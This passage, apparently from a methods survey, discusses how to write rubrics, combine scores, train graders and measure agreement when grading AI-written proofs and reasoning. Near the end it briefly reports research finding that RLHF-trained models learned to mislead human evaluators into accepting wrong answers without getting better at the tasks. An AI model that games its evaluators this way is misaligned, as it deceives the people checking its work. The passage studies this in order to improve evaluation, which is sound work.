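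Ma and colleagues told the experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist, so that a valid proof by another method could earn full marks. This combines the two kinds of rubric, because the scheme lists what a solution should contain but the expert decides on a single score. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other in 87.5% of cases. The experts had practiced together beforehand and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

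The table shows how much these percentages depend on the scale. The last column assumes that two random graders use every level equally often.

| Study | Scale and definition of agreement | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3, same score | 56.2% | 25% |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3, within one point | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | Correct or incorrect, same verdict | 90.4% | 50% |
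| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7, within one point | 87.5% | 34.4% |

Three of the four agreement figures are close to 90%, but they are not equally impressive, because two scores are much less likely to fall within one point of each other by chance on an eight-level scale than on a four-level one. That difference would be smaller if most of the olympiad scores were close to 0 or 7, because random graders who mainly used the ends of the scale would match more often. The studies also differ in problem difficulty and in who did the grading, so the table cannot show which scale is best.

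Other researchers have asked graders to name the type of error. In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) tested five models on graph theory, including 11 graduate-level proof problems. Three people who had graded graduate mathematics gave each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. For scores below 1, they also chose one type of error and wrote a sentence to justify the choice. Each grader then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. Kappa for these verdicts ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of graders.

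The range is wide partly because each figure comes from only about 55 proofs. The half point may also have widened it, since two graders who both gave 0.5 could still convert it into different verdicts. Length seems to have made grading harder too. When Nader and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 7,611 words, compared with 310 for GPT-5, and graders said they had trouble finding the core argument. Kappa for one pair of graders fell from 0.77 on the ordinary responses to 0.48 on the step-by-step ones, but for another pair it rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

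Classifying an error is harder than noticing it. The 8191 solution relies on the false rule that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime whenever *p* is prime. The converse, that *n* is prime whenever 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, is a real theorem. Three graders who all noticed this mistake could therefore put it in different GTBench categories, as an invented theorem, the right theorem wrongly applied, or an unsuitable method. In IMProofBench it could count as incorrect logic, a hallucinated fact, a conceptual error or all of these, which may be one reason agreement on those marks was low.

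Nader and colleagues report that for most topics, at least two graders independently flagged the same type of error. But the researchers pooled the five models' proofs for each topic, so two graders could have flagged the same type in different proofs. IMProofBench lets graders keep notes on how they classify borderline errors, so that they treat every model's answer to a question the same way. Two graders will classify errors alike only if they share those notes.

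### Finding the first error

Step labels avoid some of this difficulty because graders have to say where the reasoning fails, not what kind of failure it is. The best-known early example is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023 with about 800,000 labels. Labelers rated steps positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. Under this rule, graders don't have to label the disputed last line of the 8191 solution, its fourth sentence, because the first error is in the third.

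Even so, people often disagree about where the first error is. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of 3,400 solutions to math problems, Zheng and colleagues had three experts look for the first wrong step in each solution. If the three disagreed, the researchers added up to two more experts, and they dropped the solution if no three gave the same answer. They discarded roughly 30% of the solutions during annotation, which suggests that locating errors is difficult even for experts, though this figure is not an agreement rate. The remaining solutions are therefore ones on which people agree unusually well.

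Graders cannot agree on the location of the first error more often than they agree on whether there is an error, because two graders who mark the same step must both believe that the solution is flawed. Omissions are especially hard to locate. If a proof leaves out a case, one grader may mark the line where the case should have appeared, and another the conclusion that depends on it. A rubric can settle this with a rule, such as marking the first statement that does not follow from what comes before.

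### Why graders disagree about proofs

Mathematicians disagreed about how to grade students' proofs long before they graded models. Moore (2016) asked four mathematics professors to score six undergraduate proofs. The professors largely agreed that a good proof is logically correct, clear and fluent, and shows that the student understands it. Their scores still differed, partly because they disagreed about how serious the same errors were. They also disagreed about what the student had understood. Miller, Infante and Weber (2018) interviewed nine mathematicians about the points they gave to student proofs and also found that scores depended on the grader's view of the student's understanding as well as on the written argument.

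A lecturer who reads a student's proof with a missing step may know that the class covered that step last week, and can reasonably assume that the student could supply it. A grader has no such knowledge about a model, which may have skipped the step because it could not prove it. Graders who are used to marking students may therefore be too generous to models unless the rubric specifies which steps a proof may omit.

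In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had one graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant each independently grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from an undergraduate course combining economics and computer science. The assistants chose the same rubric level for solution quality in 86.67% of cases and for writing quality in 95.33%.

The assistants could agree on writing without judging it carefully if nearly all the students wrote clearly enough for the top level, even though people might be expected to agree less about writing than about mathematics. Agreement on the solution varied between the parts of the question, from 100% on the second part to 70% on the fourth. A single average would not have shown that two parts caused most of the disputes.

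The graduate assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. When ratings from an AI grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, differed from theirs, it had often found the same mistakes but assigned a lower rubric level, perhaps because the rubric left it unclear whether an error was major or minor. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. It matched the assistants on solution quality in only 67.33% of cases, and in 33.33% on the last part, which depended on the earlier ones.

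The two causes need different remedies. If graders see the same error but disagree about how much it matters, a more precise rubric can help, such as one that defines a major error as an error that leaves the conclusion unproved. If one grader missed the error, better wording won't help, and the grading needs a second reader or more time. *The Open Proof Corpus* and Mahinpei and colleagues both found that overlooked errors were a common cause, so improving the rubric can solve only part of the problem. Unlike a percentage, graders' written reasons can show which cause is at work, because a grader who missed the error will not mention it.

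### Reasoning outside mathematics

Answers about economics or medicine rarely have a single step that determines whether they are right. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analyzed grades from an earlier assessment of German university students, who had searched the web and then written a reasoned response. The data covered 631 answers to four tasks in economics and four in medicine. Two to five trained graders scored each answer on a rubric of mostly yes-or-no criteria. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

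Agreement on the total score was between 0.57 and 0.75 on all eight tasks. On single criteria it ranged from perfect to worse than chance, with an alpha of 0.04 for whether an answer about energy saving reached a clear conclusion. Baumartz and colleagues call the total a holistic score, but it is an average of the separate criteria. No grader gave an overall score directly, so the study does not show that holistic grading would have been more reliable. It repeats Schipolowski and Böhme's finding that errors on separate criteria partly cancel when the scores are added up.

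The rubric's one broader judgment, which resembles a holistic score, was a rating from 0 to 3 for whether the argument was coherent and free of contradictions. On every task, graders agreed less on this rating than on the total, with agreement values from 0.23 to 0.64. Some of the agreement on totals probably came from blank or irrelevant answers, which are easy to agree on. If a grader decided that a student had not seriously attempted the task, every other criterion automatically received the lowest score.

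Graders agreed most on some of the criteria about whether an answer mentioned a particular thing. In the task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, alpha was at least 0.85 for four of the seven criteria about acute care measures. In the economics tasks, alpha was only 0.17 to 0.36 for the coherence of the economic argument. A rubric for model reasoning could be more reliable if its criteria mainly covered things that are easy to spot, but it would then measure whether the model mentions the right things rather than whether its argument works.

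R-IDEA, a rubric for grading doctors' written reasoning, awards up to 10 points for the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, and the explanations of the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Cabral and colleagues used it to grade GPT-4, senior physicians and residents. GPT-4's median score was 10, compared with 9 for the senior physicians and 8 for the residents, yet its responses contained incorrect reasoning more often than the residents' did. The rubric was designed to assess how well doctors document their reasoning, and a model can document its reasoning thoroughly while getting part of it wrong. GPT-4's median was also the maximum score, which left little room to distinguish between better models.

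Whether a conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it is another criterion, and it matters more in medicine than in mathematics. In *MIRAMIND*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on mental-health tasks and found that they often drew more specific or more certain conclusions than the evidence supported, such as turning an account of distress into a diagnosis. Because the final label can be correct even when the reasoning contains this mistake, Xiao and colleagues assess the reasoning separately from the answer, for its usability, its logical structure and the information it contributes.

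For one of the tasks, two psychiatrists scored model-written summaries of research reviews from 0 to 2. They gave 0 to unsupported or substantially incorrect statements and 1 to partly correct or incomplete ones. Before the main grading, they worked through a pilot set to agree on the boundaries between scores. A proof rubric has less need for a criterion about unsupported statements, because any claim in a proof that goes beyond the argument is already an error.

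### Whether separate criteria bring automated graders closer to people

Many projects now have people grade a sample and an AI model grade the rest. Separate criteria might help the two agree, since each question is simpler. Huynh and colleagues tested this with two AI graders, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on school essays and the InfoBench data, which experts had scored both holistically and by separate criteria. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put the responses in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

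On InfoBench, separate questions reduced agreement. Each figure below compares an AI grader with people who used the same kind of rubric, without example responses.

| How the AI grader scored the outputs | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes-or-no questions, each in its own request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

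The steep fall in the last row resembles a halo effect. The AI graders were heavily biased toward "yes" when they answered all the questions together, and asking each question separately brought their answers closer to the human pattern. Huynh and colleagues suggest that counting every "yes" equally also hurt the analytic rubric, because some instructions matter more than others. The experts' overall scores agreed only moderately with their yes-or-no answers, at about 0.53 to 0.55, so people also judged the outputs differently under the two rubrics.

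The results for essays were mixed. On one task with a complicated holistic rubric, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 for overall scores and between 0.47 and 0.55 for separate criteria, after the researchers added examples and context. Llama did better with overall scores on that task. On the other two tasks, agreement was higher for some criteria than for the overall score and lower for others. Different people gave the overall and criterion scores, and the two rubrics covered slightly different qualities, so the comparison is less exact than the one on InfoBench. Both AI graders are also far behind current models, which may handle long rubrics better.

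Ma and colleagues found a large and consistent gain when they gave six AI graders the marking scheme for each olympiad problem but still asked for a single score from 0 to 7. The share of GPT-5's scores within one point of the experts' scores rose from 46.5% to 74.9%, and all the other models also improved. A reference solution alone helped less, and made one model slightly worse. The AI graders seem to have benefited from knowing what a solution to each problem needs and how many points each part is worth, even without scoring the parts separately. Some of the gain may have come from using the same schemes as the experts.

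Baumartz and colleagues replaced one human grader at a time with an AI grader. For 91 of 103 criteria, including the totals, at least one combination of model and instructions did not lower the group's agreement. The AI graders could match the group more easily on tasks where the human graders had agreed less. On a criterion such as the clear conclusion, where people agreed barely more than chance would predict, an AI grader can pass this test without judging conclusions well.

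## Writing the rubric, combining the scores and training the graders

Graders can score two criteria separately only if a response can do well on one and badly on the other. A designer can test this by trying to write such a response for each pair of criteria. Logic and calculation pass the test, since one of the two solutions about 8191 had faulty logic but correct arithmetic, and the other had correct logic but faulty arithmetic. "Logic" and "rigor" would probably fail it, and the designer should merge them. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) reports that university teachers often notice this overlap only while grading, when the criteria they score first account for nearly everything important about the work and leave little for the rest.

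UMass Lowell's *Proof Evaluation Rubric* has only two criteria, mathematical correctness and style, each scored from 0 to 3. They still overlap, because a proof whose style makes it very hard to check gets 0 on both. That may be reasonable, since a proof can't convince readers who can't follow it, but the designer should know that the rubric penalizes the same fault twice.

Some criteria suit students better than models. ProofSpace's *Grading Rubric* (2019), written for a course whose first units emphasize writing, gives a proof up to 2 points in each of six categories. The set-up, which means stating the claim, writing the word "Proof" and adding an introductory sentence, counts as much as mathematical correctness. A model that always follows this format would earn those 2 points even for invalid proofs.

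### Describing the levels

Sadler distinguishes two ways to describe the levels of a criterion. One uses words for amounts, from "little evident" to "an extremely high level", and the other lists typical features of work at each level. Graders can learn what to look for only from the second. In the UMass Lowell rubric, for example, a proof gets 1 for correctness if its approach needs new ideas to work, and 2 if someone can correct its errors without compromising the approach.

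Graders may still disagree about what someone can correct. This problem came up in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), where about 30 mathematicians refereed AI solutions to unpublished research problems. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and some asked where the boundaries lay. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the error or gap. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident enough not to need to review the correction. Referees for mathematics journals already make this decision, so it was probably easier to apply than a definition of "minor".

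The rubric must also specify how much a proof may leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that treat the same gap differently. The policy for olympiad solutions counts a missing argument as a substantial fault if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it, even when the intended strategy is clear. The policy for expert-level proofs counts the gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent way to prove it, and the grader has found no reason why that approach fails. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about a proof because they assumed different policies.

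This choice matters because models often skip the most important steps. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of olympiad problems, found that OpenAI's o3-mini frequently called essential steps "trivial". More than a year later, Abouzaid and colleagues' referees repeatedly described solutions that treated routine parts in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a set of instructions for people grading model proofs, requires graders to assume that the model cannot derive any step it calls trivial, because it has been told not to skip steps. A level description can address the same problem by allowing full marks on logic only if the solution justifies the step on which the result depends most.

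### Unexpected methods, inherited errors and doubt

A rubric should state what a proof must establish without prescribing the method, so "shows that no prime below 91 divides 8191" is a better line than "tests every prime below 91". The scoring schemes for *PACE* (2026), a system that writes research proofs, allow any valid method to earn all 7 points. Each scheme is drafted without using the candidate proofs, so nobody can fit it to a favored response.

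A reference solution helps graders but can mislead them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared model proofs of Euclid's propositions with those in Heath's edition. Two experts reviewed the 29 errors it reported and overturned three. In those three, the judge had faulted the model for omitting a case that Heath's proof covered but the statement given to the model did not include. A person with the same reference could easily make the same mistake, so the instructions should tell graders to check the proof against the problem statement. If a response shows that the rubric is wrong, the designer has to revise it and regrade the earlier responses. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling First Proof's second and third batches into one success rate because both the problems and the rubric changed.

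School examiners often deduct marks for an error once, then give credit for later work that follows correctly from the wrong value. This shows what else the student can do, but in a proof everything that depends on a false step remains unproved. A designer can account for both by having graders judge each later step on its own inference and record the damage to the conclusion once. Under the expert-level policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a mistake is minor if someone can correct or delete it without changing the core proof. The wrong product in the second 8191 solution is only an arithmetic slip, but it is not minor by that test because correcting it removes the only reason for the conclusion.

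Graders also need a way to record that they are unsure. Otherwise they may choose a middle score, and nobody can later tell whether a 1 or a 2 meant that the proof was half sound or that the grader was undecided. Such uncertainty is common with research mathematics. The organizers of First Proof's first round found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

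Graders who answer "not sure" should say whether they lacked the expertise or time to judge the response or found it unclear, because only the last is a fault in the response. Another grader should then assess it. Dropping these responses would distort the success rate if they contain errors more often than the rest.

### Four scores, two proofs and one total

Suppose graders score setup, logic, calculation and clarity from 0 to 3. An invalid proof gets 3, 0, 3 and 3, and a valid but terse one gets 2, 3, 3 and 1. Both total 9. The table shows the results under several rules for combining the scores.

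| Rule | Invalid proof (3, 0, 3, 3) | Valid, terse proof (2, 3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Logic counts double | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Total of at most 4 if logic is below 2 | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| At least 2 on every criterion | Fail | Fail |
| At least 2 on logic and 1 on the others | Fail | Pass |
| Overall score from 0 to 3 alongside the sum | 9, overall 1 | 9, overall 3 |

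Doubling the weight of logic separates these two proofs, but not every such pair. A valid proof might score 1 for setup, 3 for logic, 2 for calculation and 0 for clarity. With logic doubled it gets 9 of 15, the same as the invalid proof. The other three criteria can contribute up to 9 points, so to guarantee that a proof with 3 for logic beats one with 0, the weight *w* must satisfy 3*w* > 9, which means it must be more than 3. To guarantee that a 3 for logic always beats a 2, the weight must be more than 9, and the other criteria then affect the ranking only between proofs with equal logic scores.

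A cap limits the total whenever logic fails, and leaves the other scores intact for diagnosis. Its weakness is the sharp boundary, where two graders who differ by one point on logic can differ by 7 on the total. A proof scored 3, 1, 3 and 3 drops from 10 to 4, while one scored 3, 2, 3 and 3 keeps its 11. Designers who use a cap should have a second grader read the proofs near the boundary. The cap should also apply when a calculation error undermines the conclusion, because otherwise it would not limit the total for the second 8191 solution.

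Abouzaid and colleagues set a floor on grades. They told referees not to place a comprehensible and correct solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. A floor like this protects terse proofs from low grades, and a rubric can combine it with a cap on the grades of invalid ones.

A required minimum on each criterion also prevents good scores on one from making up for bad scores on another, but the minimums may need to differ. Requiring at least 2 on every criterion fails the valid proof because it is terse, so the minimum for logic has to be higher than the minimum for clarity, as in the fifth row of the table.

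The strictest version requires a response to satisfy every criterion, which can change results substantially. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used checklists to score three models' answers to 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI judge applied the checklists, and people graded a subset as a check. With partial credit, the best model scored 88.4% and the worst 81.6%. When an answer had to meet every criterion, the same two models scored 49.6% and 32.0%, so the gap between them grew from 6.8 to 17.6 percentage points. Patel and colleagues call the stricter figure a conservative lower bound, because many instructors would accept an open-ended answer that missed one item.

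This rule also compounds grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects each criterion 5% of the time, independently, a perfect response graded on a ten-item checklist fails about 40% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. The rule works best with a few necessary criteria.

An overall score alongside the separate ones shows that the sum has left something out, though it doesn't settle how to rank the two proofs. *PACE* goes further and uses only the overall score as the result, with the findings on separate points to explain it. Another option is not to combine the criteria, as in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), for which referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered 9 of 10 problems correctly and cited the literature adequately in 7. It also reported negative average exposition scores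 for a third of the system's responses, a contrast that a total would have hidden.

### Why nominal weights can mislead

A criterion affects the ranking of responses only as far as its scores differ between them. If the scores on different criteria are independent, a criterion's share of the variance in the totals is:

share = (weight × standard deviation)² ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all criteria

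Suppose a rubric scores logic and clarity, and the standard deviation is 1.2 for logic but only 0.2 for clarity, because nearly every response gets a 3 for clarity. With equal weights, clarity accounts for about 3% of the variance in total scores. Even with three times the weight of logic, its share is only 20%. Clarity would need six times the weight of logic to have equal influence.

A criterion on which nearly everyone gets the same score still matters for an absolute standard. If nearly everyone gets 3 for clarity, invalid proofs get those points too, and come closer to any pass mark. When scores vary because graders disagree, the criterion has a large influence on the totals, but much of that influence is error. Designers should look at the spread of scores in a pilot before they set the weights. They should not assume that models always write clearly, because First Proof's exposition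 scores show that they don't.

### Sadler's objection

Sadler argues that no choice of weights can fully repair a rubric with preset criteria. A teacher may judge an essay brilliant although it is not outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can name the missing quality, but it is not on the list that students received, so using it would break an implicit promise to them. Any list is also only a sample of the possible criteria. Sadler once compiled more than 50 published criteria for written work, while most essay rubrics have between 6 and 12.

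Adding the scores creates a separate problem, because experts often don't judge by adding. They may treat a serious fault as decisive, or give extra credit when two qualities occur together. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs, and a simple sum ignores any interaction between them. Many teachers respond by changing the separate scores until the total matches their overall judgment.

Sadler does not conclude that teachers should return to traditional holistic grading. He acknowledges that fatigue, the order of the essays and personal knowledge of students can distort overall judgments, and says that neither analytic nor holistic grading has a sound theory behind it.

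The objection applies only partly to proofs. Sadler was writing about tasks with no single correct answer, and excluded technical work for which agreed criteria fully define quality. A proof can take many forms, but its validity doesn't depend on the grader's taste. When a total score conflicts with an expert's judgment, graders can often check which is right, for example by testing the false rule about primes at *p* = 11. Sadler saw no comparable way to check an essay's grade. A rubric designer also doesn't owe a model the promise that teachers owe their students, so new criteria are acceptable if every response gets the same treatment.

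Sadler's test for a set of criteria is useful for proofs, however. A designer should search for excellent work that scores badly and poor work that scores well. Trying the rubric on the 3, 0, 3, 3 proof would show, before any grading began, that a plain sum can give a poor proof a high score.

### Testing an overall score as a remedy

One reply to Sadler is to keep the criteria but have graders record a separate overall score, as in IMProofBench, so that conflicts between the two are visible. A university department did this for a year in *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*. Its markers gave 3,436 examination essays an overall mark in their usual way and also chose a level on each of seven criteria.

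Before the marking, a team of three lecturers wrote down how much weight they expected each criterion to have. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the overall marks from the criterion levels and measured how much each criterion improved the predictions. The table shows the total for each of the three groups of criteria.

| Criteria | Year 2: expected | Year 2: estimated | Year 3: expected | Year 3: estimated |
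|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing skills | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

Critical thinking counted for much less than the team had expected, and no more in the third year than in the second. The department could find this mismatch only because it had both kinds of score, so the reply to Sadler holds in that respect. But the result gives little support to Sadler's preference for overall judgment. The markers' judgments did not follow the department's stated priorities, and the department later replaced holistic marking with a fully analytic method.

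The estimates don't show that markers undervalued critical thinking. Scores for critical thinking may have varied less than those for knowledge, which would lower its estimated importance for the reason given above. Some criteria also correlated at over 0.7, so the model could not reliably separate their effects. The same marker gave each essay both kinds of score and could have adjusted one to fit the other.

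That last problem would also defeat the remedy in a grading project. Graders who see the total can change a 3 for clarity to a 1 to make the total match their overall score. The grading form should therefore hide the total and lock the separate scores before the grader gives the overall one. When the total and the overall score differ on whether a proof passes, a second person should read the proof.

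### Selecting and training graders

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Frontiers in Psychology, 2022) describes how one large American testing program trained its graders and what predicted their accuracy. The graders scored short written answers in English from 0 to 2. They first studied the rubric, then anchor responses, which have agreed scores and illustrate each level. Next they scored practice sets and received feedback. To qualify, they had to match the experts' scores on at least 7 of the 10 responses in one of two sets, with no score in that set off by two points.

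During the real grading, the program mixed in responses that experts had already scored, and the study used the 644,670 scores that 1,329 graders gave to these responses. Graders who had matched the experts more often in the qualifying test were slightly more accurate later. Those who had been two points off in one qualifying set but passed on another were, on average, 0.02 points further from the experts' scores, a small difference given that the mean distance was about 0.16 points. Experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no difference.

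All the graders in this study had a four-year degree and had passed the test, so the results do not show how people without either would have done. The answers were also short texts by schoolchildren. The paper mentions an earlier study of a biology examination, by Suto and colleagues, in which the link between education and accuracy depended on how complex the answers were to judge. Grading research mathematics requires subject knowledge. In IMProofBench, some of the people who served as second grader rejected a correct solution because they did not know the theorem it cited. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the author of each problem to suggest referees from the field.

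The safest lesson is to test graders on the actual task instead of relying on their credentials, and to use more than 10 responses in the test. If none of the errors were two points off, a grader who is right only 60% of the time would reach 70% on about 38% of 10-response sets. Given two sets, the same grader would reach 70% on at least one of them about 62% of the time.

If 7 of the 10 proofs in a qualifying test are valid, a grader who passes every proof scores 70%. The test should therefore set a separate minimum score on the flawed proofs. Both the test and the anchor responses should include a terse valid proof, a polished invalid one and a correct proof by an unusual method.

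In the 2022 study, differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in grading accuracy, and differences between graders for only 3%. Some responses were hard for almost all graders. Once graders have trained and qualified, a project may gain more from having difficult responses graded twice than from looking for better graders.

Graders should not know which model wrote a response, since a model's reputation could influence them as a student's reputation influences teachers. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors could see which system each name stood for. Changing the names does not hide a model's style, which experienced graders may recognize. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to make their own judgments.

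### Whether fluent errors mislead graders

Errors in fluent reasoning mislead ordinary readers, especially when the error is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a model's reasoning about one moral scenario with a picture and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They had started with error-free explanations and inserted one type of error into some of them.

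| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. Park and colleagues also varied the wording, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("clearly", "without doubt"). Confident wording cut the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half the readers would have reported an error with neutral wording, about 38% would with confident wording. Confident wording hardly changed how much readers agreed with the model or trusted it.

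Moral scenarios have no agreed answers, and people who quickly judge one explanation differ from trained graders using a rubric. Even so, omissions were also the most common error in the models' own, unaltered reasoning, and First Proof's referees described the same fault in research proofs.

Time pressure and training on human judgments can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming tasks.

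AI graders have a similar weakness. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that nearly all the AI judges accepted fewer answers when unrelated facts interrupted the flow of a model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to solutions whose sections and lemmas closely matched the marking scheme even though the central claim was false. A human grader who works through a list of checkpoints could make the same mistake.

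None of these experiments tested mathematicians grading proofs, and mathematicians may be harder to mislead. A grading project can test its own graders by preparing a confident and a cautious version of each flawed proof and randomly assigning each grader one of the two. Before graders score clarity, the project can also require them to identify the step the proof most depends on and write down why it holds. A grader who can't do this has found either a gap in the proof or a reason to choose "not sure".

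## Measuring agreement between graders

When two graders have independently scored the same responses, the simplest way to compare them is percent agreement:

percent agreement = responses given the same score ÷ responses that both graders scored

Some of these matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

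Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each assigned scores at random but used each score as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

### Two sets of proofs with 90% agreement

Suppose two graders, A and B, decide whether each of 100 proofs is valid. The table shows their verdicts on a mixed set of proofs and on a set of mostly valid ones.

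| | Mixed set | Mostly valid set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 45 | 85 |
| Both say invalid | 45 | 5 |
| Only A says valid | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says valid | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the mixed set, each grader calls half the proofs valid, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. In the mostly valid set, each grader calls 90% of the proofs valid, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

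*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces the description of this effect as a paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti. It looks less paradoxical when we consider only rejections, the rare verdict in the mostly valid set. Each grader rejected 10 proofs in that set, but only 5 were the same. If A rejects a proof, the chance that B does too is 50%, compared with 90% in the mixed set. Percent agreement doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to count or correct rare errors. The percentages for the marks in IMProofBench have the same limitation.

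Kappa also falls as models improve, even if the graders stay equally good. Suppose each grader correctly judges 95% of valid proofs and 95% of invalid ones, and the graders' mistakes are independent.

| Proofs that are valid | Percent agreement | Kappa | Rejected proofs that are really invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 98% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 28% |

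*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves and finds that the effect becomes evident once one answer applies to more than about 60% of cases. In this example, kappa equals the reliability of a single grader's verdicts, so its low value is not a fault of the formula. When 98% of the proofs are valid, they differ little in validity, and most rejections are mistakes. Each grader would also report a success rate of about 93% instead of the true 98%.

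### What PABAK assumes

Many researchers respond to a low kappa by reporting the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For a mark with *k* possible answers:

PABAK = (*k* × observed agreement − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

For a yes-or-no mark, PABAK is 2 × observed agreement − 1, which gives 0.80 for both sets of proofs. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains, PABAK assumes that both answers are equally common and that neither grader favors one answer more than the other grader does. It depends only on the observed agreement, so it adds no information to the percentage. It is also algebraically the same as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S statistic (1954). In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) considers S of limited use because it ignores imbalance between the answers.

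In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked the labels that an AI model had given to the steps, and the links between steps, in 25 reasoning traces. The experts accepted nearly all the labels. They agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. One pair agreed on 98.8% of 415 step labels, but their kappa was −0.006. These figures imply that the two experts disagreed about five labels and never both rejected the same label.

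Ríos-García and colleagues correctly read the PABAK as confirmation that disagreements were rare. But it cannot show that the experts recognize the same errors, and there is no sign that this pair does. The experts also agreed with the AI model's labels more often (95.7%) than with each other, but this can happen simply because they reject different labels. If each expert rejects a different 4% of the labels, they agree with the labels 96% of the time and with each other only 92% of the time.

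*AVCORP* (2026), a study of AI reasoning about deception, contains a more extreme case. Two people and an AI judge marked 200 reasoning traces. On one criterion, both people passed every trace and the judge passed 199. Each person agreed with the judge 99.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Kappa between the two people was undefined because chance agreement was 100%, which makes the formula divide by zero. Their PABAK would be 1. These figures don't measure whether the two people would have noticed a bad trace.

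This makes PABAK risky as a test of quality. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement, which for a yes-or-no mark means at least 85% agreement. If 5% of proofs contain a certain error, a grader who never reports it will agree with a perfect grader 95% of the time and reach a PABAK of 0.90. Gwet's AC1, another alternative to kappa, has a similar weakness. It is 0.80 for the mixed set and 0.88 for the mostly valid one, although the graders' rejections overlap much less in the mostly valid set.

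*Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends using PABAK alongside kappa, which does no harm. When errors are rare, a better remedy is to add proofs with known flaws to the set that both graders score. The project should report agreement on the added proofs separately, because a kappa from a set with added flawed proofs does not apply to the model's ordinary output.

### Ordered scores, several graders and missing scores

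Cohen's kappa treats a 0 and a 3 as no worse a disagreement than a 2 and a 3. For ordered scores, quadratic weighted kappa uses the squared difference between the two graders' scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

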